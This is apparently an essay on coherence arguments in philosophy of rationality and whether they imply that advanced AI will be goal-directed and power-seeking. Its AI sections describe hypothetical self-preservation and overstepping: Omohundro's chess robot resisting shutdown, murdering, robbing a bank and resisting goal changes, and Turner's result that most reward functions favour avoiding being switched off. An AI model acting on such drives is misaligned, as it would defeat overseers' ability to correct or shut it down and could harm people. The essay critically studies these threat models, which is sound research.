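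The trader's own explanation is useful evidence too, but we shouldn't always believe it. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, points out that people who do something odd because of a hypnotist's suggestion won't admit that they don't know why. They make up a plausible story and believe it. The trader might likewise decide on the way home that she had wanted to try all three.

We should be just as careful about attributing hidden desires to her. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper discusses utility theorists who say that unconscious, destructive desires can stop people from maximising their utility. Piper replies that these people are still maximising something, because their conduct serves the unconscious desires. Similarly, if the trader had a hidden wish to waste money, her three swaps would count as another success. That wish would help us choose between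 the accounts only if we had evidence for it besides the swaps.

### Guiding and predicting

Korsgaard asked whether a rule can guide an agent, while Shah asked whether a description can help us predict what an agent will do. A principle can be good for one of these tasks and useless for the other. For example, the rule that people should keep their promises can guide someone who is tempted to break one, but we can't use it to predict whether he will.

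In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard makes the difference clearer by criticising philosophers who think that principles of reason simply report how certain judgements affect people. On their view, if you prove to a man that something will promote his end, he will be motivated to do it. She agrees that we can reliably predict this, but objects that "ought" then becomes a word for making predictions. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would want to go if you understood what the visit would do for you. We use "ought" in this way when we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't, something went wrong, but that doesn't show that he failed to be rational. Korsgaard adds that we might also predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when we criticise them, and nobody would conclude that reason requires it.

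The claim that nobody ever fails to take the means to his ends could be true in two ways. It might be a law of psychology. In that case it could have been false, and we could test it by finding out what people's ends are and then watching what they do. Or it might be true because we decide what people's ends are only after seeing what they have done, in which case no test could count against it and it would predict nothing. The utility functions Shah constructs fit the second case, and so does the empiricist account when it takes what people do to determine what their ends are.

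A psychological law with no exceptions would give Shah what he wanted, a way to predict an agent's behaviour from its goals. Such a law wouldn't satisfy Korsgaard, who thinks that a principle people cannot violate by their own standards isn't a principle of reason. It might satisfy Hubin, who objects only to fitting a norm to people's conduct.

Whether a principle guides someone also depends on how she comes to act. Korsgaard makes this point about belief. A woman may believe that it is raining, that the match is off if it is raining, and that the match is off, without connecting the three. Her beliefs conform to the rules of logic, but she hasn't reasoned her way to the last of them. Similarly, suppose two traders decline the final swap. One sees that it would take her back to the painting she started with, and the other leaves because her phone rings. The same utility function fits what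 both of them did, but only the first used a principle in deciding.

Guiding people also differs from assessing what they do. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, considers a version of decision theory in which utility measures how good outcomes really are, not how much someone prefers them. Such a theory could assess choices that nobody has faced before. But according to Bermúdez, it couldn't guide anyone, because people can't use the fact that one outcome is better than another in their practical reasoning.

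### Changing ends and long ones

Korsgaard's empiricist will often have to say that a person's ends have changed. Howard wanted to be well when he booked the appointment, and at the clinic he wants to get away from the needle. A history-based utility function can explain the same conduct without any change in ends. Before the trader leaves home, we could write down a single function that gives her a point for each swap, and she would maximise it all day.

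This affects what would solve the problem. If we require people not to abandon an end without a good reason, Howard can no longer excuse himself by saying he changed his mind in the waiting room. But a trader who wanted the whole sequence from the start doesn't violate this requirement, because she hasn't abandoned any end. To criticise her, we would have to limit what her utility function can reward, or find out what she really cares about. Limiting the function to paintings and money, though, wouldn't let us criticise a trader who says her taste changed between swaps.

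Either excuse can explain the same behaviour. Someone who switches from wanting A in the morning to wanting B in the afternoon behaves just like someone who wants, all along, to own A in the morning and B in the afternoon. So if we rule out only one excuse, we should expect people to offer the other.

Another difference appears when ends conflict. A utility function combines everything an agent cares about into one ranking, but the instrumental principle provides no way to do this. Howard has a means to health and a means to avoiding needles, and he can't take both. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that instrumentalists go beyond their own principle when they tell people to satisfy their desires as fully as possible. Doing so usually requires leaving some desires unsatisfied, and a rule about means gives people no reason to put total satisfaction ahead of those desires. The strength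 of a desire doesn't settle the matter either, because someone may have to suppress a very strong desire for the sake of the rest. Korsgaard thinks the word "preference" makes this problem easy to miss, because it suggests that someone has already ranked the desires.

This makes the Humean's task harder, because a list of the trader's ends isn't enough. The trader may love the landscape, love the portrait and want to keep her money, but we can't say whether the first swap was a mistake until we know how much of one end she would give up for another.

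### Must reason require any ends?

Korsgaard concluded that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends that we must have. The result about utility functions supports only a weaker conclusion. "Maximise your utility" can rule something out only if we have facts about an agent's ends that don't come from the conduct we are judging, but those ends can be as silly as we like. If the trader wants to own the ugliest painting in town, already has it, and knowingly pays to swap it for a prettier one, she has made a mistake.

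Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that utility maximisation is vacuous unless we place some restrictions on it. To win the reader's sympathy, Piper imagines "Max U.", a typical utility maximiser, buying body parts from the poor for 50 cents and selling them to the rich for $50,000. We may well want to forbid this business, but it isn't a good example of vacuity. If we know that Max wants only profit, we can tell without excluding that end that he is running his business badly when, for instance, he knowingly sells for less than he paid.

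Hubin's version of Humeanism fits this well, since he treats people's ultimate ends as brute facts about their psychology. He says we can judge an action by whether it would serve those ends in the world as it is, as the agent has reason to believe it is, or as she actually believes it is. Someone who fails even by her own beliefs has, he says, made "a special kind of practical error". On this view, if the trader lost count of her swaps, she was wrong about the facts, like the man who drank petrol. If she knew where the swaps were taking her, wanted only a painting at a good price, and paid anyway, she made the practical error Hubin describes.

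Korsgaard could raise the same problem here as she did about Howard's momentary desire. The trader wanted to save money, but in the gallery she also felt a sudden longing for the portrait, and a rule about means doesn't tell her which wish to act on. This doesn't matter for prediction, because both wishes are facts about her and we only need to know which will move her, and when. The Humean can criticise the swap by saying that it served one end and damaged another. But to call the trader irrational on the whole, the Humean needs a further fact about how she ranks the two, for example that she didn't think the portrait was worth a dollar. There may sometimes be no such fact, and then the Humean should admit there is no answer. Korsgaard could still give one if she could show that reason ranks the ends for us.

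Korsgaard's own account of willing has a related difficulty. She says that to will an end, and not merely want it, is to determine yourself to bring it about, which includes taking the means. But then a person who doesn't take the means seems never to have willed the end, and once again nobody breaks the rule. Her answer is that people can determine themselves more or less successfully. Addiction, rage or lust can weaken a person's control, so a man can will to give up heroin and fail. But to distinguish him from a man who never willed to give it up, we have to know more about him than that he took the drug. Even if reason required everyone to give up heroin, we still wouldn't know which of the two men had willed to do so.

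So Korsgaard needs independent facts about people's ends as much as Hubin does. She also needs ends that reason requires, because she wants the instrumental principle to have authority over us. Wallace sees why this is tempting. We don't have to take the means to everything we happen to desire, and this encourages what he calls a "moralizing tendency" in thinking about instrumental reason. Humeans can resist it if they claim as little for the principle as Hubin does. They can then tell the trader that she has failed by her own standard, but not that reason required her to have that standard.

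## What do coherence arguments show about advanced AI?

People who apply coherence arguments to AI want to predict what a machine will do, not criticise it for failing by its own standard. They hope to assume very little about it, perhaps only that a capable machine will not throw away things it could have kept.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, was one of the first to argue this way. In the talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others will be able to exploit it, meaning that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he also argued that systems able to improve themselves will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

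Omohundro then asked what such a system would do. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It may rob a bank to pay for chess books and tutors. If somebody tried to add checkers to its utility function, it would resist, because the change would make it play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counts against doing so.

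Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, defends the first half of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example is Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No single exchange rate fits her trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no set of relative values fits someone's trades, she could have traded differently and had more of some fruit without having less of any other.

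He notes that Alice might like some apples more than others, so the argument starts only after she has told us all her preferences. He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But we may not be able to see the mistakes that a much more intelligent machine still makes, so it will look consistent to us.

The whole argument has four steps, and each one takes something for granted.

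| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Capable systems will not accept avoidable losses | Such losses are costly enough to be worth preventing |
| If a system accepts none, we can describe it as maximising expected utility | Its preferences are complete and obey the other axioms |
| A system that fits this description pursues goals | Its utility depends on results in the world and not just on its own actions |
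| A system that pursues goals will seek resources and protect itself | Resources help with its goals, and nothing in those goals counts against taking them |

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists two other reasons to expect AI systems to have goals: goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it to.

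### Shah's objection

Shah objected to the third step. Every policy, even constant twitching, maximises some utility function over histories. Harmless systems fit that description as well as dangerous ones do, so we can't conclude from it that a system is dangerous.

Omohundro does reach a conclusion about danger, but *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that he assumes from the start that the system has goals. His 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Similarly, his conclusion that a chess robot will resist being unplugged follows from his assumption that it cares about winning future games. A contributor to LessWrong noted in May 2026 that real chess programs consider only legal moves. They play far better than any human, but they never try to hack their way out of a lost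 position.

Shah makes a similar reply to people who worry that a powerful AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose we give utility 1 to every history we would be happy with and 0 to the rest, but accidentally give a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst it can lead to is one stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense if the mistake concerns something like whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah thinks functions of that sort are a small and unusual group, and that they all lead to goal-directed behaviour. He would therefore prefer people to say that a slightly wrong *goal* can be catastrophic.

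We might try to show that an AI system has preferences by asking which of two histories it would choose if it had plenty of time to think. Shah replies that we could ask the same question about a thermostat or a rock. If we answer that rocks can't choose, we need an account of choosing that includes the AI system and excludes the rock.

His objection is only to inferring goals from intelligence, and he treats what people will build as a separate, empirical question. The LessWrong contributor also doubted that every *useful* system has goals about the state of the world, and imagined a trading system that copies a ruthlessly profitable trader whenever the trader's next move is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. Such a system would be useful, but it gets its utility from its actions and not from its profits. It might be harder to train, since engineers can measure profits every day while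 courts take much longer to decide what was legal. We can't learn how serious this practical obstacle is from a theorem about utility.

### When is the description a good one?

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (December 2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks Shah missed a connection. He suggests that a system is goal-directed if the *best* way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility.

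Fernandez gives "best" two meanings. The first is requiring the least computation. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much easier to ask what we would do if we were trying to win. The second is being the shortest. Suppose you want a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. It could just print "twitch" repeatedly, or it could model the whole universe and find the action that maximises a utility function made to fit the robot's twitches. The second program would be much longer and would predict nothing extra, so the robot isn't goal-directed. The lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language can alter the comparison only by a limited amount.

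Shah replied that this proves too much if it is supposed to show that goal-directed systems are dangerous. Many people have no better way to predict a laptop than to imagine it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection is stronger against the first meaning, which depends on what the observer knows, than against the second. Another reader observed that a mouse is goal-directed on Fernandez's definition but harmless, and thought a system is more dangerous when we have to imagine a more powerful optimiser to predict it.

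A third reader argued that, in practice, we could only tell whether a proposed AI system fits the definition by working out how it would behave and comparing that with what various maximisers would do. But if we could work out how it would behave, we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

Fernandez believes that most systems more intelligent than us will fit his definition, but he left his reasons for another essay. So he has explained what it would take for an AI system to be goal-directed, but he hasn't shown that avoiding losses is enough.

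### Pressure from within

Grace answers Shah more directly. She agrees that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but says this doesn't settle what we should expect. Coherence arguments might give us reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others without excluding any, just as a forecast of rain gives us reason to take an umbrella without ruling out a dry day.

She thinks they can do this because they apply to what goes on inside a system as well as to its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a chat. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

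Her other example is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that no longer allows morning visits. If it likes agreeing to things, it has done well. But suppose its behaviour is produced by preferences for having a membership, for having a better one and for keeping money, and it weighs these differently from one offer to the next. Then it has a reason of its own to change, and its behaviour will change when it does.

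Like Hubin and Mamou, Grace relies on facts about what an agent cares about that don't come from the conduct in question. She admits that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a machine, but argues that the behaviour must come from something physical whose parts can conflict.

She also guesses that if a creature that will trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades or for something unrelated. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. Similarly, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans gets less done than a company that keeps the same one. So Grace expects systems that become more coherent to become more goal-directed as well.

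Grace says openly that this argument is about systems that already care about fairly ordinary things. A creature that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days isn't inconsistent, so nothing inside it pushes it to change, though an owner who doesn't care what day it is might change it. If the creature has no preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways, coherence arguments may not apply to it. Grace expects AI systems with preferences to start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. That is plausible, but it comes from what we know about how people build them, so coherence at most strengthens goals that a system already has.

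AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists the conditions under which a system will reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency in its preferences and change them, the likely loss must be large enough to justify the effort, and the system must treat that loss as a reason to change. It might instead reason that each of its trades was good, so losing the money must have been good too. It would then be choosing an end to fit what it had already done, as Korsgaard's empiricist does for Howard.

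### How much do inconsistent systems lose?

Grace says we don't know how strong this pressure is, and that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) gives several reasons to think the pressure might be weak.

One is that successful organisations are often inconsistent. Suppose three directors vote on plans X, Y and Z, and rank them like this:

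| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | Z |
| Bill | Y | Z | X |
| Cath | Z | X | Y |

A company's board can have circular preferences even when none of its directors do, because one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, so presumably the inconsistency does them little harm or voting has benefits that make up for it.

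A money pump also needs a dealer who knows the victim's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Bales points out that such a dealer could usually find another way to exploit the victim. Fraudsters lie, and investors make money from people who know less about the stock market. Consistent preferences don't protect anyone against either tactic. Engineers might therefore do better to teach an AI system about finance than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

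Consistency also has drawbacks. If a system distinguishes between enough possible states of the world, no computer could calculate the expected utility of everything it might do. A system with circular preferences might have reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor drops the last preference and prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which by the original system's preferences means paying for something worse.

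Bales concludes that AI systems will probably move some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations where somebody is likely to exploit them. He may be underestimating how often such situations will arise. He mentions, but doesn't explore, the possibility that an adversary could obtain an AI system's code. The adversary could then search for inconsistencies for as long as it liked, which no dealer can do with a board of directors.

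Levine thinks competition may, over time, favour agents that we can model as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. He also gives a reason to expect such agents that doesn't depend on money pumps. Engineers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so gives the training an explicit objective. But he warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training.

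### The missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the second step in 2023. Arbital's explainer *Coherence theorems* describes these theorems as broadly showing that an agent must be using dominated strategies if we can't view its behaviour as fitting a consistent set of preferences. Thornley argued that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

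Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only how strongly an agent believes things, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it implies that any policy not dominated by another maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

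We might try to fill the gap with a separate money pump for each axiom. According to Bales, nobody has found one for continuity. A system that thinks some outcome is infinitely bad might pay a penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or even 0.1% chance of it. That may be unwise, but the system gets a lower risk of that outcome each time it pays.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. A traveller might be unable to decide between a ticket to Bangkok and a ticket to Cardiff. If she were indifferent, offering her $1 with the Bangkok ticket would make her prefer it. But the two cities are so different that she still can't decide. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness.

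There is a money pump for people like her:

1. She has a ticket to Bangkok with $1 attached, and a dealer offers her Cardiff instead. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept.
2. The dealer then offers her a plain ticket to Bangkok in exchange for Cardiff. She doesn't prefer Cardiff, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both offers, she loses $1 for nothing. But none of her preferences requires her to accept either, whereas the holidaymaker with circular preferences considered every swap an improvement. Thornley suggests that she never take anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She can still swap Bangkok for Cardiff, but she will refuse to swap back, because a plain ticket to Bangkok is worse than the one she gave up.

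The rule never makes her act against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead and has transitive preferences. A conflict would arise if she had turned down A and now had to choose between B, which she likes less than A, and C, which she likes less than B. The rule forbids B, so it would seem to push her towards C. But because her preferences are transitive, she likes both B and C less than A, and she would have taken A if she had seen this choice coming. Such a person can avoid every money pump for completeness and still have gaps in her preferences.

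Shah replied that Thornley was reading people too literally, since every theorem has assumptions and nobody lists them all when summarising one in English. He also offered a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every swap and no series of swaps can pump money out of it, then its preferences aren't circular. Thornley answered that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah agreed that completeness is doubtful, and said he had made much the same point when he wrote that no coherence argument shows that an AI system must have preferences. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

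Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if we only want to model how AI systems behave, not how they make decisions, though he doesn't explain why. If we watch the traveller swap Bangkok for Cardiff and then refuse to swap back, she looks like someone who prefers Cardiff. But next year she might choose Bangkok, with or without the extra dollar. If she keeps switching like this, we can't explain her choices by a single ranking of the tickets.

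### Is every agent a maximiser?

Shah holds that every agent maximises some utility function, while Thornley holds that a perfectly competent agent might maximise none. Both can be right because they apply utility functions to different things.

Suppose we try to find a utility function for the traveller's tickets. She doesn't prefer either city, so a plain ticket to Bangkok must have the same utility as Cardiff. Adding $1 makes no difference to her choice, so Bangkok with $1 must also have the same utility as Cardiff. But she prefers having the dollar to not having it:

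u(Bangkok) = u(Cardiff) = u(Bangkok and $1)

u(Bangkok and $1) > u(Bangkok)

No utility function over the outcomes satisfies both lines. Shah's construction instead assigns utility to whole histories of her swaps and refusals, so it counts her as maximising utility. Shah is discussing behaviour, while Thornley is discussing preferences between outcomes that we have fixed in advance.

The two objections are stronger together than separately, because they show that the second and third steps of the argument for danger both look sound only if "outcomes" means something different in each. If the outcomes are whole histories, the second step is trivially true, since we can describe every system as a maximiser whether or not it loses anything. But then the third step fails, because such a system may only twitch. If the outcomes are things like tickets and money, the third step is more plausible,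 because a system that maximises its money seems to be pursuing something. But for the second step we then need a reason to think that the system's preferences will be complete.

Grace avoids this by talking about balls and gym memberships throughout, but she claims only that there is some pressure towards goal-directedness.

Fixing the outcomes isn't quite enough either. Bales notes that we also have to know something about what the system believes. Even if we are sure a robot cares only about winning at chess, we can explain why it unplugs itself by supposing it expects this to win it more games.

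### Maximisers that settle for less

Thornley asked whether agents that don't maximise expected utility must accept avoidable losses. A proof in *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (April 2026), worked out with Jingni Yang, bears on the opposite question. It shows that an agent can satisfy all of Leonard Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between two acts, even though one has a better outcome in every possible state of the world.

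Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived them from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and the agent can compare any two acts we can imagine. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) restates his theorem that if an agent's preferences obey seven axioms, it behaves as if it maximised expected utility, using a probability for every set of states.

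The axioms require infinitely many states and give each one a probability of zero. Suppose the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, one of which will come up. The first act pays £1 whatever the number is. The second pays £1 plus a bonus of £1 divided by the number (50p if the number is 2, for example), so it always pays more. For simplicity, assume each pound is worth one unit of utility in this range.

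How much is the bonus worth? The first thousand numbers have a combined probability of zero, so the bonuses on them add nothing to expected utility. On every other number, the bonus is less than a thousandth of a pound, so its expected value is less than 0.001. The same reasoning with the first million numbers shows that it is less than 0.000001. In general, for every N,

EU(second act) − EU(first act) ≤ 1/(N + 1)

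The difference can't be negative and is smaller than any positive number, so it must be zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts and could choose either, including the worse one.

It seems strange that one of the numbers is certain to come up when each has a probability of zero. Standard probability theory rules this out through countable additivity, which requires that, for an infinite list of events that can't happen together, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their probabilities. Savage required this only for finite lists.

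If there are too many states to list in this way, as with the points on a line, the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility. Peter Wakker proved a related result in 1993, and Maxwell Stinchcombe gave an example like this one in 1997. The new proof shows that the problem affects every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, provided these conditions hold and outcomes can improve by ever smaller amounts.

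*Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists five ways to avoid the problem. We can adopt countable additivity, add an axiom that requires agents to prefer dominating acts, or restrict the acts, the outcomes or the states. A reader of the April essay pointed out that most mathematicians already accept countable additivity. In response, the essay argues that we should keep Savage's unrestricted set of acts, because an artificial general intelligence should be able to evaluate any act. That is a weak reason, since no physical machine could tell infinitely many states apart, and the essay doesn't claim that real AI systems will have this problem.

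The agent also never *prefers* the worse act. Savage's axioms do guarantee some kinds of dominance. *On rereading Savage* (2021) cites his proof that, given the first two axioms, the third is equivalent to one such principle. If the bonus were a penny on every number, the agent would take it.

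## Which assumptions about outcomes and ends restore content?

Shah could show that every policy maximises some utility function because he let utility depend on anything in a history. To make a falsifiable claim about AI systems, we have to limit what the function may reward. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the two obvious limits and found that one rules out reasonable ends, while the other doesn't exclude anything.

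### States and histories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to the preferences an agent has at a single moment, most of which it will never act on. People who want to predict what an AI system will do need a standard for a whole series of actions, so they have to decide what the outcomes of those actions are.

Suppose outcomes are states, meaning snapshots of the world at one instant, and each state has a fixed value. A coherent agent then always takes the action with the highest expected total value from that point on, however it reached its current state. Ngo imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she could have stayed in any of the three cities, and she values her money, no set of values for the cities can justify this trip. Yudkowsky would call her incoherent, which is correct if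 outcomes are states.

But by the same standard, we would have to fault an author who wants somebody to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single moment couldn't show whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. In a similar case that Shah suggested to Ngo, a musician wants to play a great song in full, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

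If each outcome is instead a complete history of the world, the author and the musician are coherent, but by Shah's construction so is everyone else, including the traveller.

Even the stricter standard may exclude nothing. The traveller comes home older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip, so she has never been in exactly this state before. Her three choices were therefore between different sets of states, and they can't conflict. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call her inconsistent, although the second offer would leave her with an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the pattern of static on a television. For the standard to exclude anything, we have to treat states as the same when they share the features that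 people consider important.

Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, since that is openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the general point. The examples of the author and the musician show that a reasonable agent can care about history, but they don't show that every agent does. If we have reason to think that a particular agent cares only about states, we can draw conclusions about its behaviour.

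### Two rooms

A robot can be in room L or room R, and at each step it can stay where it is or switch. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in L and 0 for each step in R. The discount is 0.9, which means that a reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. If the robot starts in L, its totals are:

Always staying: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Always alternating: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

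A robot that alternates is clearly not maximising this reward. To see whether it could be maximising a different one, let L be worth l and R be worth r:

Staying in L: 10l

Alternating: 5.26l + 4.74r

Moving to R and staying there: l + 9r

Alternating is at least as good as staying in L only if r is at least as large as l, and at least as good as settling in R only if l is at least as large as r. So alternating is optimal only if the rooms are equally valuable, and then everything else the robot could do is optimal too. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make the same point about a similar pair of rooms, where no reward for states makes alternating the only optimal policy.

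If we know that the robot cares only about which room it is in, and that it prefers one of them, we can conclude that it won't alternate, but only if we also know what it is able to do. Suppose something pushes it out of R after one step, so that it can settle only in L. Alternating is then the best policy whenever R is worth more than L.

The prediction also depends on what we include in a state. Suppose the robot's state consists of the room it is in and the room it was in one step earlier. We can then give the robot a reward of 1 whenever it has just arrived from the other room. Alternating earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, while staying put earns nothing. Adding the previous room to the state is enough to make alternating uniquely best, so the claim that utility depends only on states tells us little until we specify the states.

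### What a shopper can reveal

Economists can sometimes refute the claim that a shopper maximises utility just by looking at what she buys. Suppose a shopper buys fruit in two weeks at different prices:

| Week | Apple | Pear | She buys | She pays | Cost that week of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | £9 | £6 |
| 2 | £1 | £2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | £9 | £6 |

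In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and spent the remaining £3 on another apple and another pear. If she always likes more fruit, she prefers that larger basket to the week 2 basket. But she chose four apples and a pear over the larger basket, so she must prefer the week 1 basket to the week 2 basket. The same reasoning about week 2 shows the opposite, so no utility function that always rises with more fruit fits both purchases.

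In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that extends this test to any finite list of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains it as follows. A purchase reveals that the shopper prefers her basket to every basket that cost no more at the time, and strictly prefers it to every basket that cost less. A buyer is never satiated if, whatever she has, she would prefer some slightly different basket. The shopper's purchases fit the preferences of such a buyer if and only if her revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

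We can also run the test by looking for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week, which stands for what an extra pound was worth to her. For any two weeks s and t, these numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s in week t − cost of basket t in week t)

For the fruit, this gives u(1) ≤ u(2) − 3λ(2) and u(2) ≤ u(1) − 3λ(1). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3 × (λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible if both values of λ are positive.

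Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if we allow every utility function, no purchases could refute the claim that a buyer maximises utility, because a function that gives all baskets the same utility is consistent with any choice.

Afriat's theorem also relies on a fixed list of goods. If our shopper regards an apple in week 1 and an apple in week 2 as different goods, her two baskets have nothing in common, and she never chose one over the other. Economists choose the list. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, notes that a "good" can be a sum of money that someone receives on a certain date, or only if a certain event happens.

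With further assumptions, a single purchase can refute the theory. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 60p, and one that pays £1 if it stays dry costs 40p. A man buys eight rain tickets and two dry ones for £5.60. Two rain tickets and eight dry ones would have given him the same even chance of £8 or £2 for only £4.40. So he isn't maximising expected utility, provided he always wants more money and a pound is worth the same to him in any weather. But if he takes taxis when it rains, a pound may be worth more to him then, and his purchase may be sensible.

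Economists assume that a shopper always wants more fruit, and that a pound is worth the same to her whether or not it is raining, because they think this is roughly true of the people they study. Nobody thinks that reason requires either, so when purchases fail the test, the explanation may be that an assumption was false.

### Counting what lies behind a door

We may have no idea which of these assumptions are true of an unfamiliar AI system. Some researchers have tried to draw conclusions without knowing this, by asking what most possible goals would lead a system to do.

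Suppose a robot must choose between entering a cellar and entering a studio, each with three buttons. In the studio, each button lights a lamp of a different colour, but in the cellar the buttons do nothing and the room stays dark. The robot enters one room, presses one button and stops.

If the robot cares only about the light, there are four outcomes: dark, red, green and blue. It could rank them in 4! = 24 ways without ties, and darkness comes first in six of those. If every ranking is equally likely, the robot will choose the studio with probability 18/24 = ¾. But if the outcomes are histories, pressing the left button in the dark is a different outcome from pressing the right one, even though the rooms are the same. Each door then has three outcomes behind it, and the probability of choosing the studio falls to ½.

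If the robot presses three times, the way we count matters even more:

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes in the cellar | Outcomes in the studio | Probability of choosing the studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light at the end | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| All the lights it sees, in order | 1 | 27 | 27/28 |
| All the buttons it presses and lights it sees | 27 | 27 | 1/2 |

Shah's utility functions belong in the last row because they can reward particular actions. If we choose one of those functions at random, the robot is equally likely to follow any sequence of buttons in either room. So anyone who counts utility functions to argue that AI systems tend to keep their options open must first assume that these systems don't care about their own actions in this fine-grained way.

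### Turner's theorems

Turner and colleagues gave arguments of this kind a mathematical form. They studied optimal agents in environments with finitely many states, where rewards depend only on the state. They defined an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The average is over possible reward functions, and the fraction keeps the result on the same scale for any discount γ.

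Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that can never leave the "off" state has a power of ½, the average of one of these numbers. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two. A robot that can settle in one room but visit the other for only one step at a time has a power of about 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9.

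They then proved that an action tends to be optimal if it leaves the agent with more options than another action would. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and the options behind the first include a copy of the options behind the second, made of different states connected in the same pattern. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any given set of rewards favour the first door as favour the second. Being switched off leaves only one option, so in this sense most reward functions favour staying on.

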